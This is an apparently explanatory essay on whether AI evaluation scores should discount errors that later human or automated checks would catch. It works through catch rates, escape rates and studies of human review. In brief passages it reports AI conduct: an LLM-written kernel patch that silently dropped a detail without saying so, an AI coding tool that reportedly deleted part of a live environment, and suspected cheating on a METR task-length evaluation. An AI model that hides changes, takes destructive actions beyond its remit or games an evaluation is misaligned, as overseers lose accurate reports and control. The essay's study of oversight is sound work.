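# Should evaluations discount AI errors that downstream oversight would catch?

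## What it means to discount an AI error

To discount an AI error is to count it as less than a full failure because a later check is expected to stop or repair it. Many AI errors do no harm because they are caught in this way, as when an editor corrects a draft, a test rejects code, or an operator restores yesterday's database. Downstream oversight includes any human reviewer, automated checker, fallback system or rollback (a return to an earlier state) that acts after the AI has produced an output or proposed an action. Developers, regulators and customers use evaluations to judge how often an AI system fails and what it can do, and discounting errors can change the scores a good deal.

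*Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) describes a useful example, a small patch (a proposed code change) to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A large language model (LLM) wrote the entire patch, including its description. Sasha Levin, the developer who submitted it, reviewed and tested it, and the maintainer responsible for that part of the kernel accepted it. The patch correctly moved a table from one programming interface to another, but it also dropped a performance hint about where in memory to store the table, and the description did not mention this. A reader commenting on Corbet's article noticed the omission.

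Both reviewers were well placed to notice the fault. Levin had written the kernel's standard code for such tables but still missed it. In *ReviewGPT*, the maintainer, nevets (2025), explained having missed it by saying that he mistakenly believed Levin had written the patch, and Levin would not have removed the hint without saying so. Corbet (2025) later noted in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* that the LLM's part in the work surprised the maintainer.

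This patch is a failure if an evaluator scores it as the model produced it, because it contained an unexplained change that the task did not call for. An evaluator who gives partial marks could point out that the main conversion worked and that the lost hint matters little (one commenter thought that dropping it might even be an improvement). If the evaluator scores the outcome, the patch is a success, because two experts approved it and nobody reported any harm. An evaluator who scored it before the review, assuming that two experts would surely catch a slip of this kind, would have counted the error for almost nothing, even though neither expert went on to catch it.

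The same ambiguity appears in a larger study. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades code with automated tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their reviews (they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had merged). The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the proportion may well differ for current systems. A maintainer's request for changes counts as a failure if the score measures the agent alone, but as a successful catch if it measures the agent and the maintainer together. METR did not let the agents revise their patches after feedback, although human contributors normally can.

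Sometimes it is unclear whether the AI or the check failed. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* describes a reported 13-hour interruption of an Amazon cost-tracking service in mainland China in December 2025. On one account, engineers let the AI coding tool Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the working environment. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, which it said could cause trouble with any developer tool, and added mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Evaluators would have to settle that dispute to score the AI alone, but not to score the AI and its checks together.

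### Raw errors, catches and escapes

Three rates distinguish these judgements. The raw error rate is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong before any check. The catch rate is the share of those errors that a check detects. The escape rate is the share of all outputs that are still wrong after every check and repair.

People easily confuse the catch rate with the share of outputs reviewed, or with the reviewer's overall accuracy. If 95% of an AI's outputs are correct, a reviewer who approves everything is right 95% of the time and has a catch rate of zero.

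Even a carefully measured catch rate depends on what counts as a detection. *Fix What's Wrong, Keep What's Right* (2026) tested an automatic checker on mathematical models that LLMs had written for optimization problems. In one set of 442 wrong outputs, the checker labelled 245 as errors, left 171 unresolved and passed 26 as clean. Its catch rate is 94% if "unresolved" counts as a detection and 55% if not.

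Detecting an error is also not enough to prevent harm. Someone has to look at the output, notice that something is wrong, understand what it is and fix it correctly, all in time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, break human oversight into similar requirements. The overseer needs access to the relevant information, has to detect the warning sign in it and interpret it correctly, and then needs the authority and skill to intervene while intervention is still feasible.

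Looking is the easiest of these steps to record, but it is little guarantee that an error will be caught. In the experiments reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people working with an AI agent often remained highly confident after missing a silent defect, one that gave no obvious sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects in the task immediately after a visible agent failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but people in both groups were engaged with the work and still left defects unresolved.

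A reviewer can also notice a problem without understanding it, and so fix the visible symptom but leave the underlying fault. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), code reviewers may easily spot a mistake within the changed lines but find it much harder to predict how those lines will affect distant parts of the program.

Fixing an error can introduce another. In *KLEAR* (2026), a project that builds Korean test questions for LLMs, human annotators examined 301 questions that had met every automated criterion and found defects in 49. Revision under human guidance fixed 35 of them, and the project discarded the other 14. Eight of those 14 failed a criterion that they had met before the revision.

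The detail most often missing from catch rates is how long an error lasted before it was caught. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a change the company shipped to its coding tool on March 26, 2026 contained a bug that kept deleting the model's record of its earlier reasoning. Anthropic found the bug and fixed it on April 10. A catch rate would count this error as caught, even though it affected users for 15 days.

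### A worked example

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are wrong, a raw error rate of 5%. Reviewers notice 35 of the errors (70%) and miss 15. They properly repair only 28 of the 35 they notice (80%), so 7 of those remain. The total remaining is therefore 22 errors, and counting only the ones reviewers missed would understate it.

Reviewers also have 950 correct outputs in front of them. If they spoil just 1% of these by "fixing" something that was right, they add 9 or 10 new errors, and about 31 outputs end up wrong. In general, with raw error rate $r$, catch rate $d$, repair rate $p$ (counting only repairs that are correct and in time) and spoiling rate $s$, the escape rate is

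$$e = r(1 - dp) + (1 - r)s.$$

With the figures above, $e$ is 3.15%. An evaluator who discounted by the catch rate alone would report 1.5%, less than half the true figure. The formula also implies that, at these rates, reviewers remove more errors than they add only when the raw error rate is above roughly 1.75%. If the AI's error rate were lower than that, the same reviewers would make the results worse.

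Because $d$ and $p$ multiply, a weak repair step leaves about as many errors unfixed as a weak detection step. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error-checking in the US food-assistance programme, starts from 80% for each, which means 64% of the detectable errors are fixed. Lowering the detection rate to 60% had nearly the same effect as lowering the repair rate to 60%. With AI-only review, 17 jurisdictions reached their target in both cases, and with AI and ordinary review combined, 25 did in one case and 24 in the other. The AI in that simulation flags other people's errors instead of making its own, but the same arithmetic applies to AI errors. Even perfect detection of the detectable errors does nothing about the kinds of error that the check cannot detect, a limit that the simulation makes explicit and that also applies to AI errors.

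In practice, a higher catch rate can go with a higher escape rate. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one LLM attempt 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. Various AI reviewers then accepted or rejected each solution, and the LLM revised each rejected solution once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers flagged, of 48 | Repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong at the end, of 100 |
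|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 48 |
| Same model as the solver | 41 (85%) | 9 | 3 | 42 |
| Mid-tier model from another family | 27 (56%) | 12 | 0 | 36 |
| Weak model | 2 (4%) | 0 | 0 | 48 |

As a reviewer, the solver's own model caught the most errors but repaired fewer of them than the mid-tier reviewer did. It also rejected 18 of the 52 correct answers. This did little damage only because the solver kept its answer in 15 of those cases. In the other three, it changed a right answer to a wrong one. This was a pilot on 100 problems, and the difference in final accuracy between the two reviewers is not statistically significant, though the mid-tier reviewer's improvement over no review is significant.

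### Several layers

Defence in depth means using several layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the methods for reducing AI risk. The usual picture of it comes from James Reason, who studied human error. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that Reason compared each barrier to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes open and close at random. A hazard causes harm when the holes in every slice line up.

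Layered oversight is appealing partly because each independent check reduces the errors left by the one before. If a second reviewer with the same 70% catch rate independently checked the 1,000 outputs, the number of unnoticed errors would fall from 15 to 4 or 5. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for layers in AI safety because no single technique is dependable enough. But this calculation doesn't hold when failures are correlated, meaning that two layers fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance.

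Anthropic's bug passed multiple human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and an unrelated experiment hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. When Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty change, with fuller access to the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and the older Opus 4.6 did not. The company does not say whether a person or an AI wrote the change. Either way, a long list of checks is weak evidence of a low escape rate until someone measures what gets past them.

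### What the score is for

Whether a discount is reasonable also depends on what the score is for. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 125 papers and found that different communities use the same terms for different purposes. Developers and regulators run "capability evaluations" to decide whether a system is safe to release. Companies that adopt AI use the term for testing whether a system can do particular tasks in their own organisation.

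Benchmarks compare models under constant test conditions, so that a difference in scores reflects a difference between the systems. A discount for oversight would make the scores harder to compare unless every model got the same reviewers. Tests for dangerous abilities look for the worst that a system can do. If a model can write a working cyberattack, a good monitor may make the attack less likely to succeed, but the model still has the ability and evaluators have to report it.

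A hospital or bank deciding whether to deploy a particular system needs to know how many errors will reach patients or customers, and how much review it must pay for to keep that number down. A raw score may not show this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. The two are practically tied in a model ranking, but the second is cheaper to run for an organisation that pays the reviewers.

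There are three main positions on the discount. The first is to score the AI together with its checks, because the errors that get past them are the ones that hurt people. The second is to score the AI alone, because checks vary from place to place and may be weak or missing where the system is deployed. The third is to allow the discount only for checks whose catch rate has been measured on real or realistic errors.

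## The case for scoring the AI together with its checks

Scoring an AI system together with its checks counts only the errors that reach patients and customers. It also allows a fair comparison with the usual alternative, in which people do the work without the AI and make mistakes of their own. Suppose a clinic's staff leave errors in 8% of records when they work alone and in 4% when they review AI drafts. If an evaluator rejects the AI because 10% of its unreviewed drafts contain errors, the clinic's error rate stays at 8% instead of falling to 4%.

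Some official guidance partly supports this approach. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do and to reproduce its tools, guardrails and filters in the test environment. Where an absolute pass mark is hard to define, it suggests comparing the system with equivalent human performance. Measuring checks that are actually running is more modest than subtracting errors that a check might catch, and the paper also advises evaluators to consider which risks emerge if the guardrails fail. It acknowledges that such results are difficult to compare across deployments.

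### An AI as a second check in the laboratory

Radpour (2026) makes the boldest version of the argument in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*. Radpour targets LabSafety Bench, which tests whether AI models can recognise hazards in scientific laboratories. Radpour says its creators judged current models unsafe to deploy, particularly for designing experiments and running them autonomously, because the models did not surpass 70% accuracy at identifying hazards.

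Radpour replies that laboratories already rely on people, who get tired, overlook hazards outside their focus and grow used to small departures from the rules. An AI that misses three hazards in ten may still notice some of those that a researcher misses. If the researcher finds a share $h$ of the hazards, the AI finds a share $a$, and their misses are independent, then the share that both miss is $(1-h)(1-a)$. Radpour works through three cases:

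| Case | Human finds | AI finds | Human alone misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human, weak AI | 80% | 60% | 20% | 8% |
| Ordinary human, average AI | 80% | 70% | 20% | 6% |
| Tired human on a night shift, average AI | 50% | 70% | 50% | 15% |

Even the weak AI, which falls well short of the 70% mark, cuts missed hazards from 20% to 8%. The tired researcher gains the most. These percentages are illustrative rather than measured.

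The calculation depends heavily on the human's and the AI's errors being independent. If the human finds 80% of hazards and the AI finds 70%, the share they both miss could range from zero, if they never miss the same hazard, to 20%, if the AI misses everything the human misses. The share depends on how many of the human's misses the AI finds, which can't be determined from the AI's overall accuracy. If the AI found only 30% of them, the pair would miss 14% of hazards instead of the 6% expected under independence.

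Radpour accepts that the benefit requires human and AI errors to be weakly correlated, and expects them to be, because a language model does not tire or develop tunnel vision in an emergency. This is a good reason to expect an AI to help with lapses of attention, but a weaker one when a hazard is obscure, because the researcher and the model may both lack the knowledge to recognize it.

In one comparison, people and an AI model erred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini and members of the public the same questions on factual knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. The model answered 68.9% correctly, and the majority vote of the human raters was correct on 49.9%. If their errors had been independent, the human majority would have been right and the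 model wrong on about 15.5% of all questions. The actual figure was 8.9%, so the human majority was right on fewer than three in ten of the questions the model got wrong. The raters were laypeople facing hard questions, and experts might well have done better.

Radpour's calculation also assumes that the researcher stays just as alert when working with the AI. If their errors are independent, the researcher's own detection rate would have to fall from 80% to 33% before the pair missed more than the researcher used to miss alone. But if the AI finds only 30% of the errors the researcher misses, a fall to 71% is enough to eliminate the benefit. The researcher also has to act on the AI's warnings. Radpour mentions this condition but treats false alarms as mere friction, although people who get many false alarms may start ignoring the true ones.

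A more basic problem with using this argument to justify a discount is that Radpour's AI checks a person, whereas discounting an AI error means relying on a person to check the AI. If the AI only provides an extra check, a hazard it misses leaves the researcher no worse off than without the AI, as long as the researcher is still looking for hazards. But a mistake by an AI that designs the experiment creates a hazard that might not otherwise exist.

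The arithmetic gives the same answer in both cases. If a plan is wrong 30% of the time and the researcher misses 20% of the faults, the error rate is again 6%. But the researcher's 80% success rate must now apply to finding faults in a plan that an AI wrote, which is a different skill from noticing hazards in their own laboratory. The benchmark's creators worried most about uses of this second kind, experimental design and autonomous operation. Radpour therefore makes a good case for adding a mediocre model as an extra check for hazards, but a much weaker case for discounting errors in the plans it writes.

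### READY: how much review does a system need?

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does put a person in the checking role, and it proposes a method for scoring an AI agent and its human reviewers as one system. The two systems that were 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy but needed very different amounts of human review come from this study. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and nearly all of the paper's authors work at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers.

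The test case is the clinical audit. An agent receives a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It has to find the evidence, apply the relevant clinical standard and answer yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate". It also gives its confidence as a percentage.

A single confidence threshold decides what happens next. Verdicts at or above it go through without review, and the rest go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole system is then

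$$R = c \cdot a + (1-c) \cdot a_h,$$

where $c$ is the share of cases that go through without review, $a$ is the share of those that are right, and $a_h$ is the share of the reviewed cases that end up right. Raising the threshold sends more work to clinicians, and if the agent's confidence is informative it also raises $a$, because the agent keeps only the cases it is surest about.

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 750 cases, which they split in half. They used the first 375 to find the threshold that sent the fewest cases to clinicians while keeping estimated reliability five points above the target. They then applied that threshold, unchanged, to the other 375. A system qualified only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability reached the target.

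This second step guards against a threshold that fits the first half by luck. The five-point margin was also necessary. Across a range of targets, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with it and only 46% without it.

At a reliability target of 76%, 15 of the 16 systems qualified. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were nearly tied in accuracy on the first half of the cases, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. GLM-5.2 was among the most accurate systems but failed to qualify, because its threshold sent only 10.9% of cases to review and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was too close to the target to meet it once the confidence bound was applied. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported so few distinct levels of confidence that it could qualify only by sending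 every case to a clinician.

Benchmarks of professional work such as GDPval, which compares AI work products with those of experts, do not measure how much review a system needs.

### The assumed reviewer

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of the escalated cases in this study would end up right ($a_h = 0.9$), but no clinician reviewed them. Because $R$ is a weighted average of $a$ and $a_h$, and $a$ stayed below 0.9 throughout, no system could exceed 90% reliability at any threshold.

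They attach no statistical confidence to the assumed part, describe every result as conditional on it, and report a break-even value, the lowest $a_h$ at which a system would still qualify with its threshold unchanged. This value is 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for Sonnet 5. A hospital could in principle measure whether its own reviewers reach it.

The hospital would have to measure the right thing, however, because $a_h$ is easily mistaken for a catch rate. Clinicians also receive cases that the AI got right but was unsure about, and every one of those that they leave alone adds to $a_h$. The published results for the second half of the cases are detailed enough to recover the counts:

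| Second half, 375 cases | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted without review | 228 | 264 |
| Wrong among those accepted | 50 | 43 |
| Sent to a clinician | 147 | 111 |
| AI wrong among those sent | 65 | 50 |
| Reliability if $a_h = 0.9$ | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Reliability if $a_h = 0.7$ | 74.9% | 79.7% |

GPT-5.4 was already right on 82 of the 147 cases that went to a clinician, so a clinician who approved everything would have an $a_h$ of 0.56 and a catch rate of zero. A clinician who never changed a right answer to a wrong one would have to find and correctly repair about 50 of the 65 errors (77%) to reach 0.9, but only about 21 (32%) to reach 0.7. At 0.7, that clinician would succeed on 70% of reviewed cases while leaving about two-thirds of the errors uncorrected.

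With $a_h$ at 0.7 and the thresholds unchanged, GPT-5.4's estimated reliability falls to 74.9%, short of the target. Sonnet 5's falls to 79.7%, and it still qualifies. Part of Sonnet 5's advantage in these rows comes from higher accuracy. The two systems were tied on the first half of the cases, but on the second half Sonnet 5 was right 75% of the time and GPT-5.4 69%.

GPT-5.4 made 115 errors, and at this threshold its confidence on 50 of them was high enough that they never went to a clinician. Even if clinicians had corrected every error they saw, the model's reliability would have reached only 86.7%. An evaluator who discounted all 115 errors because "a human is in the loop" would be discounting 50 that no clinician saw.

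Chatrath and colleagues also chose new thresholds for each assumed value of $a_h$, keeping the target at 76%. If reviewers were perfect, GPT-5.4 would need review of 27.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 of 25.6%. At $a_h = 0.8$, the figures are 68.8% and 41.6%, and nine of the 16 systems have to send every case to a clinician. Sonnet 5 needs less review each time, but the size of its lead depends on $a_h$, which nobody measured, and so does whether many of the other systems are worth deploying at all.

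The amount of review depends on the definition of success too. When Chatrath and colleagues also required a run's procedure to have no disqualifying faults, average review across the range of targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

### Learning to defer

The confidence threshold belongs to an older family of methods. In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence is high enough and abstains otherwise, and researchers study how its error rate falls as it abstains more often. Learning to defer also accounts for whoever receives the remaining cases. If mistakes by the model and the person are equally harmful and review is free, the best rule is to hand over a case whenever the person is more likely than the model to get it right. The model should therefore keep a hard case if the person is even more likely to get it wrong.

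This line of work supports scoring the AI together with the person checking it, because the most useful model for a given person is the one that is right where that person is wrong, which may not be the most accurate one. Chatrath and colleagues add that a deferral rate is not enough to judge a deployment, because it does not measure what happens to the deferred cases. But their threshold uses only the AI's confidence, so it does not separate cases a clinician would settle easily from cases that neither the clinician nor the AI could settle.

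That distinction made a large difference in the experiment with GPT-5-mini. Xu and colleagues picked out a set of questions on which the model was least confident. The model answered 37.7% of these correctly, and the unaided human majority answered 28.4% correctly, down from 49.9% across all the test questions. Passing the whole set to those people would have made the results worse. Clinicians auditing records in their own field should do far better, but the drop suggests that a reviewer's average accuracy is a poor substitute for $a_h$, because the reviewed cases are harder than average by design.

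Xu and colleagues tried several routing rules, including one that also compared the model's confidence with the person's. The best combination of human and model answers was right on 69.3% of questions, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The study was far too small to establish a difference of that size. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

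When the raters saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, their accuracy on the low-confidence questions rose to 38.3%. Most of the gain came on questions the model had answered correctly. A discount depends on the questions it had answered wrongly, and on those the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

### Measuring the end result

Radpour, like Chatrath and colleagues, combines a figure for the AI with a separate, assumed figure for the person. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that this can fail even when both figures are sound, because good evidence for each of two steps is not automatically evidence for the two in sequence. For example, a benchmark may have tested a bare model on short legal questions, while a study of how lawyers review AI output may have used a different product on one firm's own cases. An evaluator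 can combine the two results only if the system, people, conditions, outcome and period match, or if separate evidence shows that the differences do not matter.

Reynolds gives the example of legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented content) because the AI drew on retrieved documents. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds proposes an audit that records what each step of such an argument extends to new cases, and on what evidence. An evaluator can also avoid having to connect the steps by measuring the final, reviewed work directly. READY allows this, since an evaluator can replace the assumed $a_h$ with the recorded outcome of each reviewed case. The evaluator then doesn't need to assume a catch rate, at least for the workflow and people tested.

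### When a stopped paper counts as a success

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, built a social science research pipeline and measured it from end to end. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed questions, criticised research designs and drafted papers, while fixed code prepared the data and ran the statistics. A human researcher had to approve the research question, then the identification strategy (the reasons for reading a statistical association as cause and effect), and finally publication. In a comparison pipeline, the same model also wrote the code for the data and statistics, and no human approved anything.

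Each pipeline ran 100 times, 25 times on each of four datasets, and three experts graded the results. The comparison pipeline failed in 72% of runs and the pipeline with human approval in 16%. The gap was widest on the dataset that appears least in published research, a population register from Qing-dynasty China. On that dataset, the failure rates were 88% and 16%.

Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a failure only if the output that finally went forward contained a critical defect. If the human researcher refused to approve a flawed paper, the run counted as successful containment. In one run, the pipeline tried to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China had affected inflammation by comparing rural with urban residents. This method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the scheme, and a statistical test showed that their trends differed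 even before it began. Early drafts understated this problem, but the human researcher declined to publish, so the run was counted as a success.

This is a sensible way to count harm to readers, since a false claim in an unpublished paper misleads nobody. But it makes the research itself look better than it was. The experts judged that 35% of the runs with human approval lacked a credible identification strategy, yet only 16% counted as failures, so at least 19 of the 100 runs had a flawed design that was not counted. The share of runs without a credible identification strategy fell by about half, from 69% to 35%, while the headline failure rate fell by more than three-quarters.

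The scoring rule also has a loophole, because a researcher who rejected every paper would have a failure rate of zero. To rule this out, readers would need to know how many runs the human stopped and how many of those were sound, but Zhu and colleagues report neither. The comparison pipeline produced sound papers in 28 of its 100 runs. The pipeline with human approval produced at most 65, since the other 35 runs failed on identification. It may well have doubled the number of sound papers, but that depends on how many the human rejected.

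The experts were also meant to grade without knowing which pipeline had produced a run, but a record that ended in a human refusal could have come from only one pipeline.

Human approval was only part of the difference between the pipelines. In 80 further runs on two of the datasets, Zhu and colleagues switched the human approvals and the fixed code on and off separately, with 20 runs for each combination:

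| | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% failed | 35% failed |
| No fixed code | 45% failed | 70% failed |

Fixed code alone cut the failure rate from 70% to 35%. Adding human approval then lowered it to 20%, a difference of three runs in 20.

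## The case for scoring the AI alone

The main reason for scoring the AI alone is that developers release a model once, but each customer decides how carefully to check its work. In the research pipeline that Zhu and colleagues tested, a researcher could stop any paper. Another team could use the same model with nobody in that role, and that team's readers would receive every error the model made.

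### One model, many workplaces

The share of AI errors that oversight catches depends more on the workplace than on the model. Gaube and colleagues treat oversight as a combination of the overseer's task, the people who do it, the organisation around them and sometimes supporting technology, such as an automatic warning system. A hospital and a small firm could buy the same model but differ in all of these.

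Individual users also differ in how carefully they check AI output. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals. Experts more often broke the task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often copied and pasted the output or reviewed it superficially. Twenty people are too few to estimate how often each group catches errors, but novices are probably more likely than experts to miss the same error.

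Many AI actions get no human check. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports Anthropic data showing that new users of Anthropic's coding tool automatically approve every action in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. These users may still read the finished code, but nobody checks each action before it happens. Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* cites Anthropic's finding that 73% of agent actions on its API appear to have a human in the loop in some way. Suppose those humans caught 90% of errors, and errors were equally common in the other 27% of actions. The overall catch rate would be 66%, and an evaluator who assumed 90% everywhere would report less than a third of the errors that remained.

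But some checks are built into the product. Cursor's *Auto review* describes an automatic classifier that allows or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent. Cursor tested the classifier through the same software that runs it for customers, and ran cases repeatedly to find unstable decisions. If the classifier allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, its instructions were usually too vague. An evaluator can reasonably include a check like this when scoring Cursor's product, but a company that builds its own product on the same model doesn't get the classifier and needs to know the model's error rate without it.

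A score for the AI alone also depends on choices that evaluators make. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports three estimates of how long a task the model could complete. METR got 11.3 hours when it counted runs with suspected cheating as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered none of these estimates robust. Cheating is different from an honest mistake that a reviewer could fix, but the example shows how much a scoring rule can change the result. Evaluators can at least publish their rule and apply it to every model, whereas they can't hold constant the reviewers at thousands of companies.

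### How a discount hides change

Two models can have the same discounted score even though one makes three times as many errors. The figures below assume that reviewers fix every error they catch and introduce no new ones.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw errors | 20 (2%) | 60 (6%) |
| Assumed catch rate | 70% | 90% |
| Errors caught | 14 | 54 |
| Errors that escape | 6 (0.6%) | 6 (0.6%) |
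| Escapes if the catch rate is 10 points lower | 8 (0.8%) | 12 (1.2%) |
| Escapes with no check | 20 (2%) | 60 (6%) |

Both models score 0.6%, but Model B's reviewers have to find nearly four times as many errors, and each percentage point their catch rate falls short lets through three times as many. The two columns could also describe one model before and after an update that tripled its raw errors. If the evaluator raised the assumed catch rate from 70% to 90% at the same time, the score would stay at 0.6%. Customers might learn that the model had deteriorated only when the check failed and the escape rate jumped to 6%.

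Even an accurate discount makes differences between models harder to detect. If one model makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs and another makes 60, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. But if reviewers catch 90% of each model's errors, an evaluator who counts only uncaught errors would expect to see about 2 and 6, which could easily differ by chance.

Something similar happened to Anthropic in 2025, when bugs in its systems lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* acknowledges that the company's evaluations did not pick up the decline users were reporting. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, the company says this was partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Here the model corrected its own errors instead of a reviewer doing so, but in both cases a test that counts only final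 results misses the errors that were corrected.

Evaluators can avoid most of this masking by reporting the raw error rate, catch rate and escape rate together. Masking is a good reason to publish the raw error rate, but that rate alone would not show a decline in oversight. If a model's raw error rate stayed at 2% while its reviewers' catch rate fell from 90% to 30%, seven times as many errors would reach users.

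### Pressure to fix the source

Suppose a customer will accept an error rate of at most 1%. Model B's developer could improve the model until it met that standard, or point to reviewers expected to catch 90% of its errors. The second option is much cheaper for the developer, especially if the customer pays the reviewers and nobody tests whether they catch that many.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, makes a related argument about the public sector, based on a survey of 41 policy documents covering tools such as COMPAS, which predicts whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. Green argues that these policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because a government that would not trust an algorithm to decide alone adopts it on the understanding that a person has the final say. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, for example, the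 state's supreme court was worried about errors and bias in COMPAS but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. Green thinks that, given those doubts, the court should have kept the scores from judges until the tool improved. Green also argues that if an algorithm needs a significant number of human overrides, the agency should improve it or, failing that, stop using it.

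Green also argues that human oversight moves the blame from the people who chose the system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the technology's vendors blamed the operators. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term "moral crumple zone" to reviewers in this position, who are held responsible for failures they lack the authority or information to prevent. In its example, a person reviews 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day, which allows 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, and approves freezes that the agent should not have proposed. The book recommends fixing the earlier step, where the agent based its plan on an attribute it had inferred,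 instead of relying on the reviewer to catch the result.

A drawback of scoring the AI alone is that it gives developers no reason to build good checks. If an AI makes errors in 6% of cases and a check catches 70% of them, errors get through in 1.8% of cases. A developer could lower that to 0.6% either by cutting the AI's error rate to 2% or by raising the catch rate to 90%. Users are equally safe either way, as long as the check keeps working, and improving the check may cost less. The incentive argument for scoring the AI alone is strongest where the catch rate is only assumed, or where the developer gets the credit while someone else bears the cost of reviewing and the blame when it fails.

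### Reviewers in name only

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a person officially supervises the AI but cannot in practice exercise independent judgement. The reviewer may lack the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to challenge it. Their perspective article does not estimate how common this is. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in LLM applications, distinguishes "ceremonial" sign-off from substantive review. It notes repeated warnings in the literature that ceremonial sign-off replaces substantive review when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent enough.

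The law can encourage token human review. Twenty of the 41 policies in Green's survey restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does. Read literally, such a rule no longer applies once an agency adds a person who approves everything. Fourteen other policies emphasise human discretion, and the remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

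Green concludes from the research that people are unlikely to provide any of these forms of oversight reliably. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges did override risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm had recommended for release. However, an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County found that staff were able to override many of its errors.

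Much of this evidence concerns predictions about people, which may be unusually hard to check. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will be arrested again, while someone reviewing an LLM's work can often run the code or open the cited document. How well reviewers do this at work is still unclear. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most writing on the subject is conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to look at how people oversee AI in real settings.

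Green does not want governments to abandon human oversight either. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before it could use the algorithm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how to tell whether review is real or nominal. Reviewers should be able to do the task unaided, have enough time for each decision, and record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Organisations can test reviewers by planting faults and counting how many the reviewers find. The paper does not count operators as reviewing if they never override a machine known to make errors.

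Applying that standard requires knowing the AI's error rate before review. As Kasneci and Kasneci point out, if reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the model may be very good or the review may be a formality. Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93% of coding agents' requests for permission, which is consistent with either explanation. But if a separate test has shown that 2% of an agent's proposals are wrong, someone who reviews 300 a day should see about 30 errors in a five-day week. A week without any objections would be strong evidence that the review was a formality. Evaluators who want to credit human oversight therefore have good reason to score the AI alone first.

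### When a human makes the AI more dangerous

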